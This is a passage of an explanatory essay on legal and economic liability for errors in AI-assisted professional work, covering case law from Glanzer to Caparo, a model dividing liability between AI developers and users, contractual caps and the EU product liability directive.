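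The count of cases does not show that sanctions have no effect, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If that number grew tenfold while the cases grew fivefold, the rate of error per filing would have halved. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases, so they may be catching more of them. People who represent themselves, the largest group in the American cases, have no licence to lose. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check a random sample of filings from before and after a well-publicised sanction. The count does show that many lawyers still file unchecked work, even though their opponents have much more reason to look up each citation than a valuer's client has to check a valuation.

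### The moral crumple zone

The best-known phrase among critics of this view, *moral crumple zone*, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it. By this argument, a signature can identify someone to blame without making the work any safer.

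Several facts about professional work support her. The Law Gazette argues that as firms split legal work into faster and more fragmented processes, any one lawyer finds it harder to keep the continuous control that the law assumes. Professionals also do not always make a real choice of tool. According to Social Science Space, Grammarly is among the tools in recorded cases of AI hallucination, so even automated proofreading carries some risk. Paying for a specialist product does not remove that risk. Research tools sold to lawyers invented material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though newer versions may do better.

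Supporters reply that the signer can decline to sign. A pilot whose automatic controls fail has seconds to react and cannot hand back the aircraft, but a valuer can hold the report until someone has looked up the third sale. In many of the recorded cases, people had plenty of opportunity to check. In one from 2026, the AI's output to the lawyer included a warning to check the provisions it cited. The judge could not understand why the lawyer ignored the warning, and found the conduct closer to a serious lack of care than to dishonesty, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026).

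The reply is convincing for valuations, audits and court filings if the person who signs is free to refuse. A junior employee with forty reports to finish by Friday may not be. The firm can refuse for them, by taking on less work or allowing more time, so the better version of this view puts the cost on the firm. English law already makes employers pay for the negligence of their staff. In its 2025 ruling, the High Court also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

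Refusing is harder to defend in a hospital, where a scan that nobody reads may harm the patient more than one that a radiologist reads with an imperfect tool. The Taskforce's own examples of negligence in not using AI add to the difficulty. An auditor who must use AI because there are too many transactions for people to review cannot check every transaction the AI passed as normal. The auditor can fairly answer for the choice of tool, the tests on past frauds, and the sample that staff examined by hand. The auditor had little chance of catching an error that gets past all of these, so making the auditor pay for it requires a different justification, such as the auditor's ability to insure against it.

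## The view that professionals should owe little to strangers

Everyone in this debate accepts that a careless valuer is liable to the client who hired it. Holders of this view would mostly limit liability to that client. They think a lender or bond buyer who wants protection against the valuer's mistakes should ask for a contract, check the figures, or use valuers with a good reputation. The central statement of the view is Goldberg's *Accountable Accountants* (1988). According to Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Goldberg opposes making auditors liable to outsiders because auditors' concern for their reputation already gives them enough reason to detect fraud.

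### The case for a narrow duty

The first argument is that a document can reach many more people than the client who paid for it. Suppose a consultant charges a property developer $10,000 for a report on house prices in one city, and the developer posts it online. If 500 investors rely on a wrong number in it and lose $20,000 each, the losses come to $10 million, a thousand times the fee. The consultant didn't choose those readers and couldn't charge them. A firm liable for losses like these might raise its fees for everyone, refuse risky clients such as start-ups, or keep its reports private.

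Part of an outsider's loss is often somebody else's gain. In the valuation example, the borrower overpaid by $40,000, which the seller kept. Lawyers call the borrower's loss *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property, and courts are more reluctant to award damages for it than for physical injury. The example of the £100 check counted the lender's whole £50,000 as a loss to society. If £40,000 of that had gone to a seller, the check would be worth making only when the AI's error rate was above 1.43%. A valuer with a 20% chance of having to pay also stops checking below that rate, so here the low chance of recovery would do no harm. The argument has limits, because wrong prices also misdirect loans and make everyone spend more on protecting themselves.

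Outsiders can also bargain. Goldberg (2002), in *A Reexamination of Glanzer v. Shepard*, looks at the firms that weigh and test cargoes. The fees that buyers and sellers pay cover these firms' liability, so both sides have a reason to assign the risk of a wrong measurement to whoever can bear it most cheaply. In a typical oil contract, the two sides jointly appoint an inspector, split the cost and agree to be bound by the findings, so neither is a stranger to the inspector. Traders accept that a binding figure will sometimes be wrong because they need a quick, final answer.

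A lender could make a similar bargain over AI. If a tool errs in 1.4% of valuations, checking the sales, which costs the valuer £100, prevents an average loss of £490 per valuation. A lender with no right to sue would bear all of that loss, so it would gain by paying the valuer anything less than £490 to check. The lender would need to know that the valuer uses AI, have some idea how often the tool fails, and be able to tell whether the valuer checked the sales. A copy of each land registry entry would show that the valuer had done so.

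The argument that outsiders pay nothing for the work is weaker. Companies buy audits largely because banks and investors want to see audited accounts, and the borrower in the example paid for a valuation because the lender required one. Shore (2000), in *Watching the Watchdog*, argues that helping investors and creditors is the main purpose of an audit, and that auditors should answer for negligence to any investor who reasonably relied on their report. He points out that auditors already take outsiders into account. If a client's loan agreement limits its interest costs, for example, the auditor may test the interest figure more thoroughly because the bank will rely on it. Auditors can also spread the risk across the fees of their many clients.

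### Beans and balance sheets

American law on what professionals owe strangers grew out of two New York cases, both with opinions by Judge Benjamin Cardozo. In the first, the importers Bech, Van Siclen & Co. sold 905 bags of beans to Glanzer Brothers, who agreed to pay by the weight on a certificate. Bech hired public weighers and told them who the buyer was. The weighers sent Glanzer a copy of the certificate, and Glanzer relied on it when paying. When Glanzer went to resell the beans, it found they weighed 11,854 pounds less than certified, and it sued the weighers for the $1,261.26 it had overpaid.

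The weighers in *Glanzer v. Shepard* argued that their contract was with the seller. Cardozo (1922) held that they also owed the buyer care, because its use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction". They knew the buyer would rely on the weight to work out the payment. He did not think the principle was new, since a surgeon who sets a child's arm badly is liable to the child even if the father pays the bill.

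The second case concerned Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended on borrowed money. Its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of just over $1 million when the company was insolvent. They supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors, but were not told which ones. Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern before, demanded a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and relied on it when lending to Stern. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

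People who work with AI output may recognise the mistake behind the certificate. A junior accountant had totalled the money customers owed. An employee of Stern then wrote $706,843.07 of invented sales below the total, and the accountant added them to it. The accountant said afterwards that he had assumed the entry was correct and thought it could be checked later.

In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence, but his court threw out the $187,576.32 that a jury had awarded Ultramares on that ground. He feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", a phrase that courts still repeat. According to Goldberg, the difference is that the weighers could see exactly who relied on them, while the auditors could not be expected to allow for the problems of an ill-defined crowd.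 Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim.

### Wider and narrower rules

Later American courts have divided into roughly three groups, and Shore sorts the leading cases this way. Some follow *Ultramares* and require something close to a contract. New York's highest court later added that the auditor must have done something that links it to the outsider, as the weighers did when they sent Glanzer the certificate.

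A second group follows section 552 of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that judges can adopt. The section covers *negligent misrepresentation*, a claim for loss caused by relying on a carelessly made false statement. It makes a professional liable to a person, or a limited group, whom the professional means to guide or knows its client means to guide, but only for losses from the transaction the professional had in mind or a substantially similar one. The professional does not need to know the outsider's name. If Stern had told its auditors that it wanted the accounts to borrow from one of a few finance companies, Ultramares would have had a much better case.

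The third camp thinks professionals owe care to anyone they could reasonably foresee relying on their work. In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), the Rosenblum family had sold their business to a retailer, Giant Stores, for shares in the company. Giant's audited accounts were false, and the shares became worthless. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that auditors owe care to everyone they should foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. New Jersey's legislature narrowed the rule in 1995.

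California's highest court rejected that approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors in Osborne Computer blamed its auditor after the company went bankrupt before its planned share offering. The court held that an auditor owes its general duty of care only to its client, though people within the limited group of section 552 can claim for negligent misrepresentation. Much as holders of this view do, the court reasoned that an auditor plays a secondary part in a company's failure and could end up paying far more than its fault deserves, and that investors can protect themselves by contract. It also doubted that wider liability would produce better audits.

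English law began to allow strangers to sue over careless advice in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that someone who gives careless advice can be liable without a contract if they have assumed responsibility to the person relying on it. But the bank had expressly refused that responsibility, so the agency lost its case.

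*Smith v. Eric S Bush* (1990) is the closest of these cases to the valuation example. A building society hired surveyors to value a modest house, charged the buyer for the valuation and gave her a copy. The surveyors failed to notice that the chimney breasts had been removed, leaving the chimneys above without proper support. One chimney later fell through the roof. The Lords held that the surveyors owed the buyer a duty, because they knew she would probably rely on their valuation when buying the house. The lender usually hires the valuer in England, so the known outsider there is the homebuyer, whereas in the example it is the lender.

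In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics maker, and then taken it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit when there was really a loss. The Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to Caparo as an investor, because the law requires an audit so that shareholders can supervise the company together, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Foster (2024), in *Legal evolution in the financial realm*, sets out the case's test for a duty: the loss must be foreseeable, the parties must have a sufficiently close relationship, or *proximity*, and imposing a duty must be fair and reasonable. He regards proximity as the main barrier for investors and wants English law to drop it for audits.

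### Who could sue over the valuation

The table applies these rules to the house the valuer priced at $440,000 after the AI tool returned a false sale. The valuer knows which lender will use the report. The lender later sells the loan to another bank, and a pension fund buys bonds backed by a pool of such loans. "Yes" means only that the law would recognise a duty. The claimant would still have to prove that it relied on the report and that the valuer was careless.

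| Rule | The lender | A bank that later buys the loan | The pension fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glanzer* and *Ultramares* | Yes, especially if the valuer sent it the report | Probably not | No |
| Section 552 and *Bily* | Yes | Only if the valuer knew that the report would also guide buyers of the loan | Almost certainly not |
| *Rosenblum* | Yes | Probably, if the valuer could foresee that the report would reach it | Doubtful, since it never received the report |
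| *Hedley Byrne*, *Smith* and *Caparo* | Probably | Probably not | No |

The lender has a claim under all four, so even the stricter courts protect the most obvious victim of the AI error. The courts disagree mainly about the second bank. The pension fund does badly everywhere in the table, although an Australian court did hold a rating agency liable to investors in the *Bathurst* litigation. An investor who relied on PwC's free paper about charging points also does badly.

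These rules come from cases about scales, ledgers and chimneys, so applying them to AI is an inference. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, very few disputes over AI liability had reached the courts by July 2026. One that did was a Canadian claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misled a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. FBT Gibbons' *AI chatbots hallucinations and legal risks* reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But the passenger was the airline's own customer, so the case does not show how a court would treat a stranger.

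The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects the old test to carry over to AI in England. In its draft statement of January 2026, it said that nobody is liable for economic harm without a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* notes that this relationship generally involves a contract but doesn't have to. The final statement in July kept the overall approach, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

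### An audit certificate as an opinion

Investors who buy shares in a public offering in the United States can avoid these rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue the accountants who certified the company's figures, without proving that the accountants owed them a duty at common law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed their right to bring these suits.

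*Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* concerned Bloom Energy, which makes fuel-cell servers. Bloom sold servers to banks, leased them back and sublet them to customers. It recorded these deals as ordinary rentals in its 2016 and 2017 accounts, which PwC audited, and included the accounts in the documents for its 2018 share offering. Bloom later decided that it should have recorded the deals as loans, and its share price fell. Shareholders argued that PwC was strictly liable for the misstatements, meaning liable even if it had not been careless.

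The court disagreed. According to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025), it held that due diligence is a defence for accountants and that an audit certificate is "nothing more than an opinion". Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, a false opinion creates liability only if the speaker didn't hold it, it contains a false statement of fact, or it misleads by omission. The court also reasoned that audits would become prohibitively expensive if auditors had to guarantee every statement their clients made.

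This could protect auditors whose AI tools miss something. An auditor who believes the accounts are fair because the software passed every transaction is giving a sincere opinion. Investors would have a stronger case if the auditor had hidden that nobody reviewed the software's work, since they may assume that an audit opinion rests on a proper audit. No court decided that point in *Hunt*.

The ruling also suggests how a court might separate the facts in a valuation from the opinions. The court observed that numbers can be facts in some places and opinions in others, and Bloom's classification depended on a judgment about how long its servers would last. The valuer's $440,000 is likewise a judgment, but the claim that a nearby house sold for $520,000 is a false statement of fact, as AI hallucinations often are. A lender suing under ordinary negligence law would not need this distinction,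 because professionals can be liable there for careless opinions too.

### Whether a warning about AI defeats reliance

If a duty depends on accepting responsibility, a professional might hope to escape it by refusing responsibility, as the bank in the Heller case did. Foster explains that in a Scottish case against the auditors Bannerman, the judge thought knowledge gained during a routine audit could create a duty to the client's bank, and counted the lack of a disclaimer against the auditors. British audit firms then made disclaimers standard. In *Barclays Bank v. Grant Thornton* (2015), the English Commercial Court upheld one against Barclays, which it treated as a sophisticated party able to look after itself.

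The surveyors in *Smith* also had a disclaimer, but the Lords refused to enforce it because it was unreasonable under a 1977 statute. The buyer of a modest home had little practical alternative to relying on the valuation. A disclaimer may therefore protect a professional against the lender in the example but not against an ordinary homebuyer. Goldberg finds American courts generally hostile to certifiers' attempts to limit their liability by contract, even in commerce, which weakens his own argument that the parties can allocate the risk among themselves.

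A note that says only "we used AI" does much less than these disclaimers. It doesn't say that the valuer refuses responsibility or that the figures are unchecked, and most readers would assume that a professional had reviewed them. The Taskforce's view is that telling a client about AI does not excuse careless work. There is no obvious reason why disclosure alone should leave a stranger worse off. However, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the draft statement listed disclosure among the factors that could affect whether reliance on a chatbot is reasonable, along with the chatbot's marketing, its intended users and what society has come to expect of such systems.

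According to the final version, as reported in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a court is less likely to treat a business as having made or adopted a statement if the business clearly labels it as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. The business may still imply something about how well the tool was built or tested. The law firm Slaughter and May says that a person who merely passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

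But a valuer who did that would not be selling a valuation. Lenders want a professional's signature, and signing a report without qualification is a natural way to adopt what it contains. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement makes liability more likely for someone who adopts AI output or publishes it without adequate oversight. English courts have not yet ruled even on whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, calls it odd that a human adviser who gives detailed advice for a fee could reduce her duty to nothing with a general disclaimer.

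A warning can also reduce the damages without defeating the claim. English courts can reduce an award for *contributory negligence*, where the claimant's own carelessness helped cause the loss, and the Taskforce thinks this is more likely in commercial settings. Suppose the valuer warned the lender that the AI had supplied the sale prices and that someone should confirm them, and the lender ignored the warning. If the valuer still owed a duty and a court found the lender a quarter to blame, the lender would recover $16,500 of its $22,000 loss.

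Clear warnings are more useful than vague ones. A lender that reads "nobody checked the sale prices" can refuse the report or pay for a check, which is the choice that holders of this view want lenders to have. A standard warning that AI "may" have contributed to the work gives the lender nothing to act on, and if every valuer uses it, the lender can't avoid it by going elsewhere.

### Whether reputation is enough

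If the law does little to discipline professionals, reputation has to provide most of the discipline. Partnoy points out that a firm that certifies bad work may gain in the short term, for example through fees from a grateful client, and loses future business only if investors later discover that the certificate was wrong. He also asks why writers who doubt that reputation keeps the sellers of shares honest should trust it to discipline the firms that vouch for those sellers.

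Customers therefore have to notice the error, work out that the professional missed it, and switch to someone else. Glanzer discovered that beans were missing because somebody weighed them again when he sold them, but nobody routinely values a house again while the borrower keeps paying. If the borrower defaults two years later and the house sells for $330,000, the lender has to work out whether the original valuation was wrong or the market fell.

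At an error rate of 1.4%, a valuer who never has to pay damages will spend £100 looking up the sales only if it expects each uncaught error to cost it about £10,200 in lost business. If lenders notice and trace one such error in five, each discovery has to cost the valuer about £51,000. If they trace one in twenty, it has to cost about £204,000, which may be more than a small firm's whole trade with that lender.

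Reputation protects some readers better than others. A bank that orders thousands of valuations a year can compare each valuer's figures with later sale prices and drop the ones who are often wrong. Software can now make that comparison cheaper, and could look up the land registry entry for every sale in the bank's files. Such a bank is close to the well-informed outsider that Goldberg and the California judges assume, and it can negotiate for whatever checks it wants. The pension fund sees only a loan-to-value ratio. A family buying a house may meet a valuer once in ten years, and will probably never hear about that valuer's mistakes in other people's valuations.

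## The view that AI developers should share the liability

The main argument for making developers pay part of the loss is that a developer can reduce errors for everyone who uses its tool, while one valuer's careful checks protect only that valuer's lenders. Suppose 500 valuers use the same AI tool, each for 200 valuations a year, and it returns a wrong sale price in 1.4% of them. Using the figures from the £100 check, looking up the sales every time would cost the valuers £10 million a year, and the errors they still missed would cost lenders about £21 million. If the developer could cut the error rate to 0.2% by spending £3 million a year, the valuers would not need to check, and the total cost would fall from £31 million to £13 million.

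The developer also knows the error rate best. A valuer who writes 200 reports a year would receive about three wrong prices, but roughly one such valuer in seventeen would receive none and might conclude that the tool never fails. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that providers know how they tested a system and what data they trained it on, while the businesses that operate it may not, and that providers should then bear more of the liability. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK government has voiced a similar worry that businesses may be "on the hook" for risks they can't fully understand or reduce, because those risks arise further up the supply chain.

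### Accuracy, price and effort

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, work out when sharing liability would help. They model a developer that sells predictions and a user who acts on them and may harm someone else. In one example, the user is a doctor deciding whether to give a patient an intensive treatment. The AI predicts whether the patient has the disease, and is right with probability *q*. The developer chooses *q* and sets the price, and a higher *q* costs more to provide. The doctor then decides how much effort to put into finding out whether the treatment would benefit this patient. Nobody else can see this effort, which is measured by *e*, the probability that the doctor finds out. The doctor treats the patient if the AI predicts the disease, unless they have learned that the treatment would do no good. Treating a healthy patient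 causes a harm of *c*.

The law makes the doctor pay a share α of any harm, and the developer pays the rest. When the AI has predicted the disease, the doctor can expect to pay

α × (1 − *q*) × [*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *e*)] × *c*

where *v* is the chance that the treatment would benefit someone who has the disease. The part in square brackets is the chance that the doctor goes ahead, and effort lowers it. Suppose the AI is right 96% of the time, *v* is 50% and the harm is £50,000. Finding out for certain would then prevent an average of £1,000 of harm for each patient with this prediction. A doctor who pays for all the harm saves the full £1,000, but a doctor who pays half saves only £500 and makes less effort.

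Full liability for the user also gives the developer the right incentive to improve the tool. A doctor who pays for all the harm will pay more for a tool that causes less of it, and a developer with no competitors can charge the whole difference. If better predictions would save the doctor £300 per patient, the developer can raise its price by £300 per patient, so it will make the improvement whenever it costs less than that. If the developer had to pay for part of the harm, the doctor would take less care. The developer would also hold back on accuracy, because doctors take less care as a tool improves, and the developer would pay for some of the resulting harm. Obidzinski and Oytana prove that full user liability therefore gives the best possible outcome when the user judges the AI correctly.

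The answer changes when the user overrates the tool. Suppose the doctor believes the tool is right 98% of the time when it is right 96% of the time. Effort that would prevent £1,000 of harm then seems worth only £500, even if the doctor must pay for all of that harm. So the doctor takes too little care, however the law divides the liability.

Sharing liability can lead a developer to choose a better level of accuracy. The developer is paid what the doctor believes an improvement is worth. If accuracy rises from 96% to 98% but the doctor's belief rises only from 98% to 99%, the developer is paid for half of the improvement and invests too little in accuracy. If the doctor overestimates each improvement, the developer spends too much. A developer that pays for part of the harm has to consider the errors that actually happen, so its choice is usually closer to the right one.

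Sharing liability can also make the doctor more careful if it leads the developer to sell a less accurate tool, though people who want developers to pay usually hope for better AI. The doctor has less reason to make an effort when they bear less of the liability, but they will try harder if the tool is worse, and this may more than make up the difference.

Neither benefit is certain. When the doctor overestimates improvements in the tool's accuracy, a developer that has to pay a share of the damages will make an excessively accurate tool less accurate. When the doctor underestimates them, the developer might make the tool better or worse. Underestimating improvements is probably normal with good tools, since a doctor who thinks a 96% accurate tool is right 98% of the time can notice at most two of the four percentage points it could still gain. Overestimating a tool's accuracy also matters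 more as tools improve, because an overestimate of one percentage point hides a twentieth of the errors of a tool that is right 80% of the time, but half the errors of one that is right 98% of the time.

These results depend on there being only one seller, which can charge users everything the tool is worth to them. Obidzinski and Oytana note that in Miceli and Segerson's model of a competitive market, the producer should pay for all the harm when customers misjudge the risk. The results also depend on both the developer and the user being able to afford to pay. Hay and Spier found earlier that it may be best for a manufacturer to cover part of the harm when its customer can't, and a small valuation firm facing a large claim could easily be such a customer.

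The victim in the model is passive, whereas a lender can order a second valuation. The doctor works on a question the AI doesn't answer, while a valuer who looks up a sale is checking the AI's answer. The model therefore fits valuers only loosely. When professionals underrate AI, as some do, those who pay for all the harm make too much effort rather than too little.

### Splitting the payments or adding a payer

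The model also assumes that somebody pays compensation for every loss, but in the £100 example the lender recovers only one loss in five. The table shows the most the developer could gain by cutting the error rate from 1.4% to 0.5%, counting both the higher price it could charge valuers and any compensation it would no longer have to pay.

| Who compensates the lender | The valuer checks if the error rate is above | Developer's gain per valuation |
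|---|---|---|
| The valuer, for one loss in five | 1.43% | £90 |
| The valuer and the developer, who each pay half of those same claims | 2.86% | £90 |
| The valuer for one loss in five, and the developer for another one in five | 1.43% | £180 |
| The valuer, for every loss | 0.29% | £135 |

If the valuer and the developer split the same payments, the developer has no more reason to improve the tool than before. A better tool saves the developer £45 in compensation, but the valuer will now pay only £45 more for it. The valuer also has half as much reason to check. Sharing helps in this example only if the developer's payments come on top of the valuer's, so that the lender recovers more often. Even then, the developer gains £180 because nobody is checking, so the improvement prevents £450 of loss. A valuer who pays for every loss checks at both error rates and catches most of the errors,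 so the improvement is worth only £135, and the developer can charge the full £135 for it.

### Why claims seldom reach the company behind the model

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce distinguishes companies that build a tool for one job from companies that train general-purpose models, often called foundation models. According to A&O Shearman, the maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. The company that trained the underlying model would seldom owe one, because such models have so many uses that a claimant would struggle to show that this one was foreseeable.

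A developer that has sent out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage developers from fixing faults, but thinks the risk of leaving faults alone will probably be greater, because the developer may breach a duty it owed anyway, and more people will suffer losses and sue.

A lender would find it harder than a patient to win a claim against the developer, because it lost only money and would usually need to show that the developer had accepted responsibility towards it. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a model or application is unlikely to count as making a statement to a chatbot's users. The claim is more likely to succeed against the business that presents the chatbot as speaking for it. In the valuation example, the valuer made the statement by signing the report.

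Strict liability would not help the lender either. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, it generally applies only when AI is part of a physical product, such as a robot, and causes death, injury or damage to private property. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, said in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as saying that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so until the law changes, the person harmed bears the loss.

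The developer's position is weaker when the AI acts on its own. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the business using the AI, or both would be liable for harm that the AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It contrasts this with deliberate misuse, such as a stabbing, where the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the link between the knife's manufacturer and the injury. If an AI's decision also broke that link, there might be nobody to sue.

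When an AI agent finds the sales, decides the value and sends it to the lender, no person comes between the developer and the lender, as one does when a tool gives a valuer three prices. But Freshfields says this part of the statement is about causation, so a lender with a purely financial loss would presumably still have to show that the developer owed it a duty.

### The squeezed middle

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most of these questions between the businesses involved. In *AI in Practice*, McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Beale & Co, write that AI providers' terms typically contain broad exclusions and limits on liability. They describe a potential "liability gap", in which the provider limits its own liability, the professional takes primary responsibility and insurers end up bearing the loss.

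A&O Shearman describes the businesses between the model company and the person harmed as the "squeezed middle". Suppose a lender wins £50,000 from a valuer over an AI error, and the toolmaker's contract limits what the valuer can recover from it to a year's fees, £2,400. The valuer bears the other £47,600. A large valuation firm might negotiate a cap of £50,000, but if the toolmaker can recover only £5,000 from the company whose model it uses, the toolmaker bears the other £45,000. The model company pays at most £5,000 in either case.

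The valuer could instead use the 1978 statute that lets one liable party recover a contribution from another. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, warn that contract terms may limit or prevent such a claim. The valuer can also claim only from someone liable for the same damage, and a developer will seldom be liable to the lender for a financial loss.

These terms have a reasonable defence. An exclusion clause leaves the professional with nearly all the liability, which is the best rule in the model when users judge the AI correctly. A toolmaker that covered every loss would have to raise its price, so careful valuers would help pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Valuers would also have less reason to check the tool's output.

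But the defence depends on professionals knowing how reliable the tool is. McNerlin and colleagues point out that users can't properly audit the models, control updates or be sure of being told when performance changes. A valuer who accepted an exclusion clause because the tool rarely erred might still be bound by it after an update made the tool worse. The toolmaker could promise a maximum error rate and pay only for losses above it. The valuer would still answer for ordinary errors, and the toolmaker would answer for the tool's reliability, which it knows best. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues more broadly that contractual limits distance the companies that create AI products from the harm they cause, and make it less likely that the people harmed will recover anything.

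### The European directives

The European Union has gone further than English law for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. National parliaments must pass laws to put it into effect. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and the firm knew of no progress in five other countries.

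Software counts as a product under the directive, including AI that people use over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must make this easier in several ways:

- Once a claimant has a plausible case, the court can make the developer disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
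- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules that protect against that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system is one of the directive's examples.

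The developer can try to rebut each presumption. It can't escape liability to the injured person through a contract, and it can't make a defective product safe just by adding a warning. When a defective component, such as a model, makes the whole product defective, the claimant can seek the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's maker.

None of this would help the lender. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, so the borrower who overpaid $40,000 for a house has no claim under the directive, and neither would a welfare recipient who lost a payment. A patient injured because an AI tool missed a tumour might have a claim. The buyer in *Smith v. Eric S Bush*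 might also have had one if an AI survey tool had overlooked the unsupported chimneys, because one of them fell through her roof. If she had discovered the fault before the chimney fell, she would have had no claim under the directive for overpaying.

Even when someone is injured, a developer might argue that the software itself worked and that its false answer was only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. Courts have yet to decide this.

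A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have reached more kinds of loss. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one, whatever the system's level of risk. Obidzinski and Oytana note that it was withdrawn in February 2025. For harms that the product directive does not cover, a claim against a developer therefore depends mainly on national law.

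### Strict liability or malpractice

If courts start to hear more claims against developers, they will need a standard to judge them by. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) compares AI modellers with doctors and lawyers, whose professions largely set their own standard of care through custom. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Rebecca Crootof lists Choi's three tests for allowing an occupation this privilege: the work must be so uncertain that practitioners need room for judgement, it must sometimes cause serious harm even when done well, and society must depend on it.

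Choi thinks AI development passes the first two tests. Training a model involves a good deal of trial and error, and even competent work produces some harmful results. But in 2024 he didn't think society depended on AI yet, so he saw little reason to protect developers and favoured strict liability for the time being. As AI becomes part of everyday life, he expects courts to switch to ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on basic standards, and to the malpractice standard where the work still rests on judgement.

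The choice between the ordinary and professional standards could decide many cases. In Crootof's example, a jury applying the ordinary standard could find OpenAI's precautions inadequate even if its competitors did less. Under the professional standard, OpenAI could argue that it isn't liable because it does more than most similar companies. Crootof agrees with Choi about strict liability for now, but worries that an early court ruling on the standard would be hard to reverse.

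Choi's third test is also becoming easier to meet. The Taskforce now thinks that a radiologist or an auditor can be negligent for *not* using AI, which suggests that some professional work is becoming dependent on it. By Choi's reasoning, that dependence weakens the case for strict liability just as professionals lose the freedom to avoid the tools. If the developer is then liable only for falling below the industry's customs, and the professional only for falling below the profession's, a person harmed by an error that both took customary care to avoid could recover nothing from either.

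### Uses that the developer did not foresee

The main objection to making developers pay is that they can't foresee every use. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next query will be used for a valuation or a birthday poem. If it had to pay for all the resulting losses, it would have to recover the cost through its prices. Suppose one query in a hundred is used for a valuation and creates an average liability of £250. Spreading that over all queries would add £2.50 to each, and people using the model for other things would pay nearly all of it. The company might prefer to ban professional use in its terms instead.

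This objection is much weaker against a company that makes a tool for valuers. It knows what its customers do with the prices, can test the tool on past sales, and can charge valuers for the risk without charging anyone else. Even a general-purpose developer can foresee that its model will sometimes invent facts, since this is a well-known fault, but it can't foresee how much money will depend on one of them. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, although this liability again covers only injury and damage to property or data.

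Making the toolmaker pay therefore seems fairer than making the model company pay, but it gives clients someone else to sue only when the toolmaker and the professional are different businesses. Deloitte makes its own in-house platform, so a client who sued the platform's maker would still be suing Deloitte.

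## The view that intermediaries should pay without fault, up to a cap

What a claimant has to prove matters a good deal if the firm named on the report is usually the only one worth suing. Some scholars would not require proof of carelessness. Under this rule, called strict liability, a valuer would pay for a wrong sale price in a report it signed, however carefully it had worked. One mistake could then ruin a small firm, so these scholars would also cap the amount. Their proposals come from an American debate about auditors and company fraud, and they fit AI errors only in part.

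### Why some scholars gave up on fault

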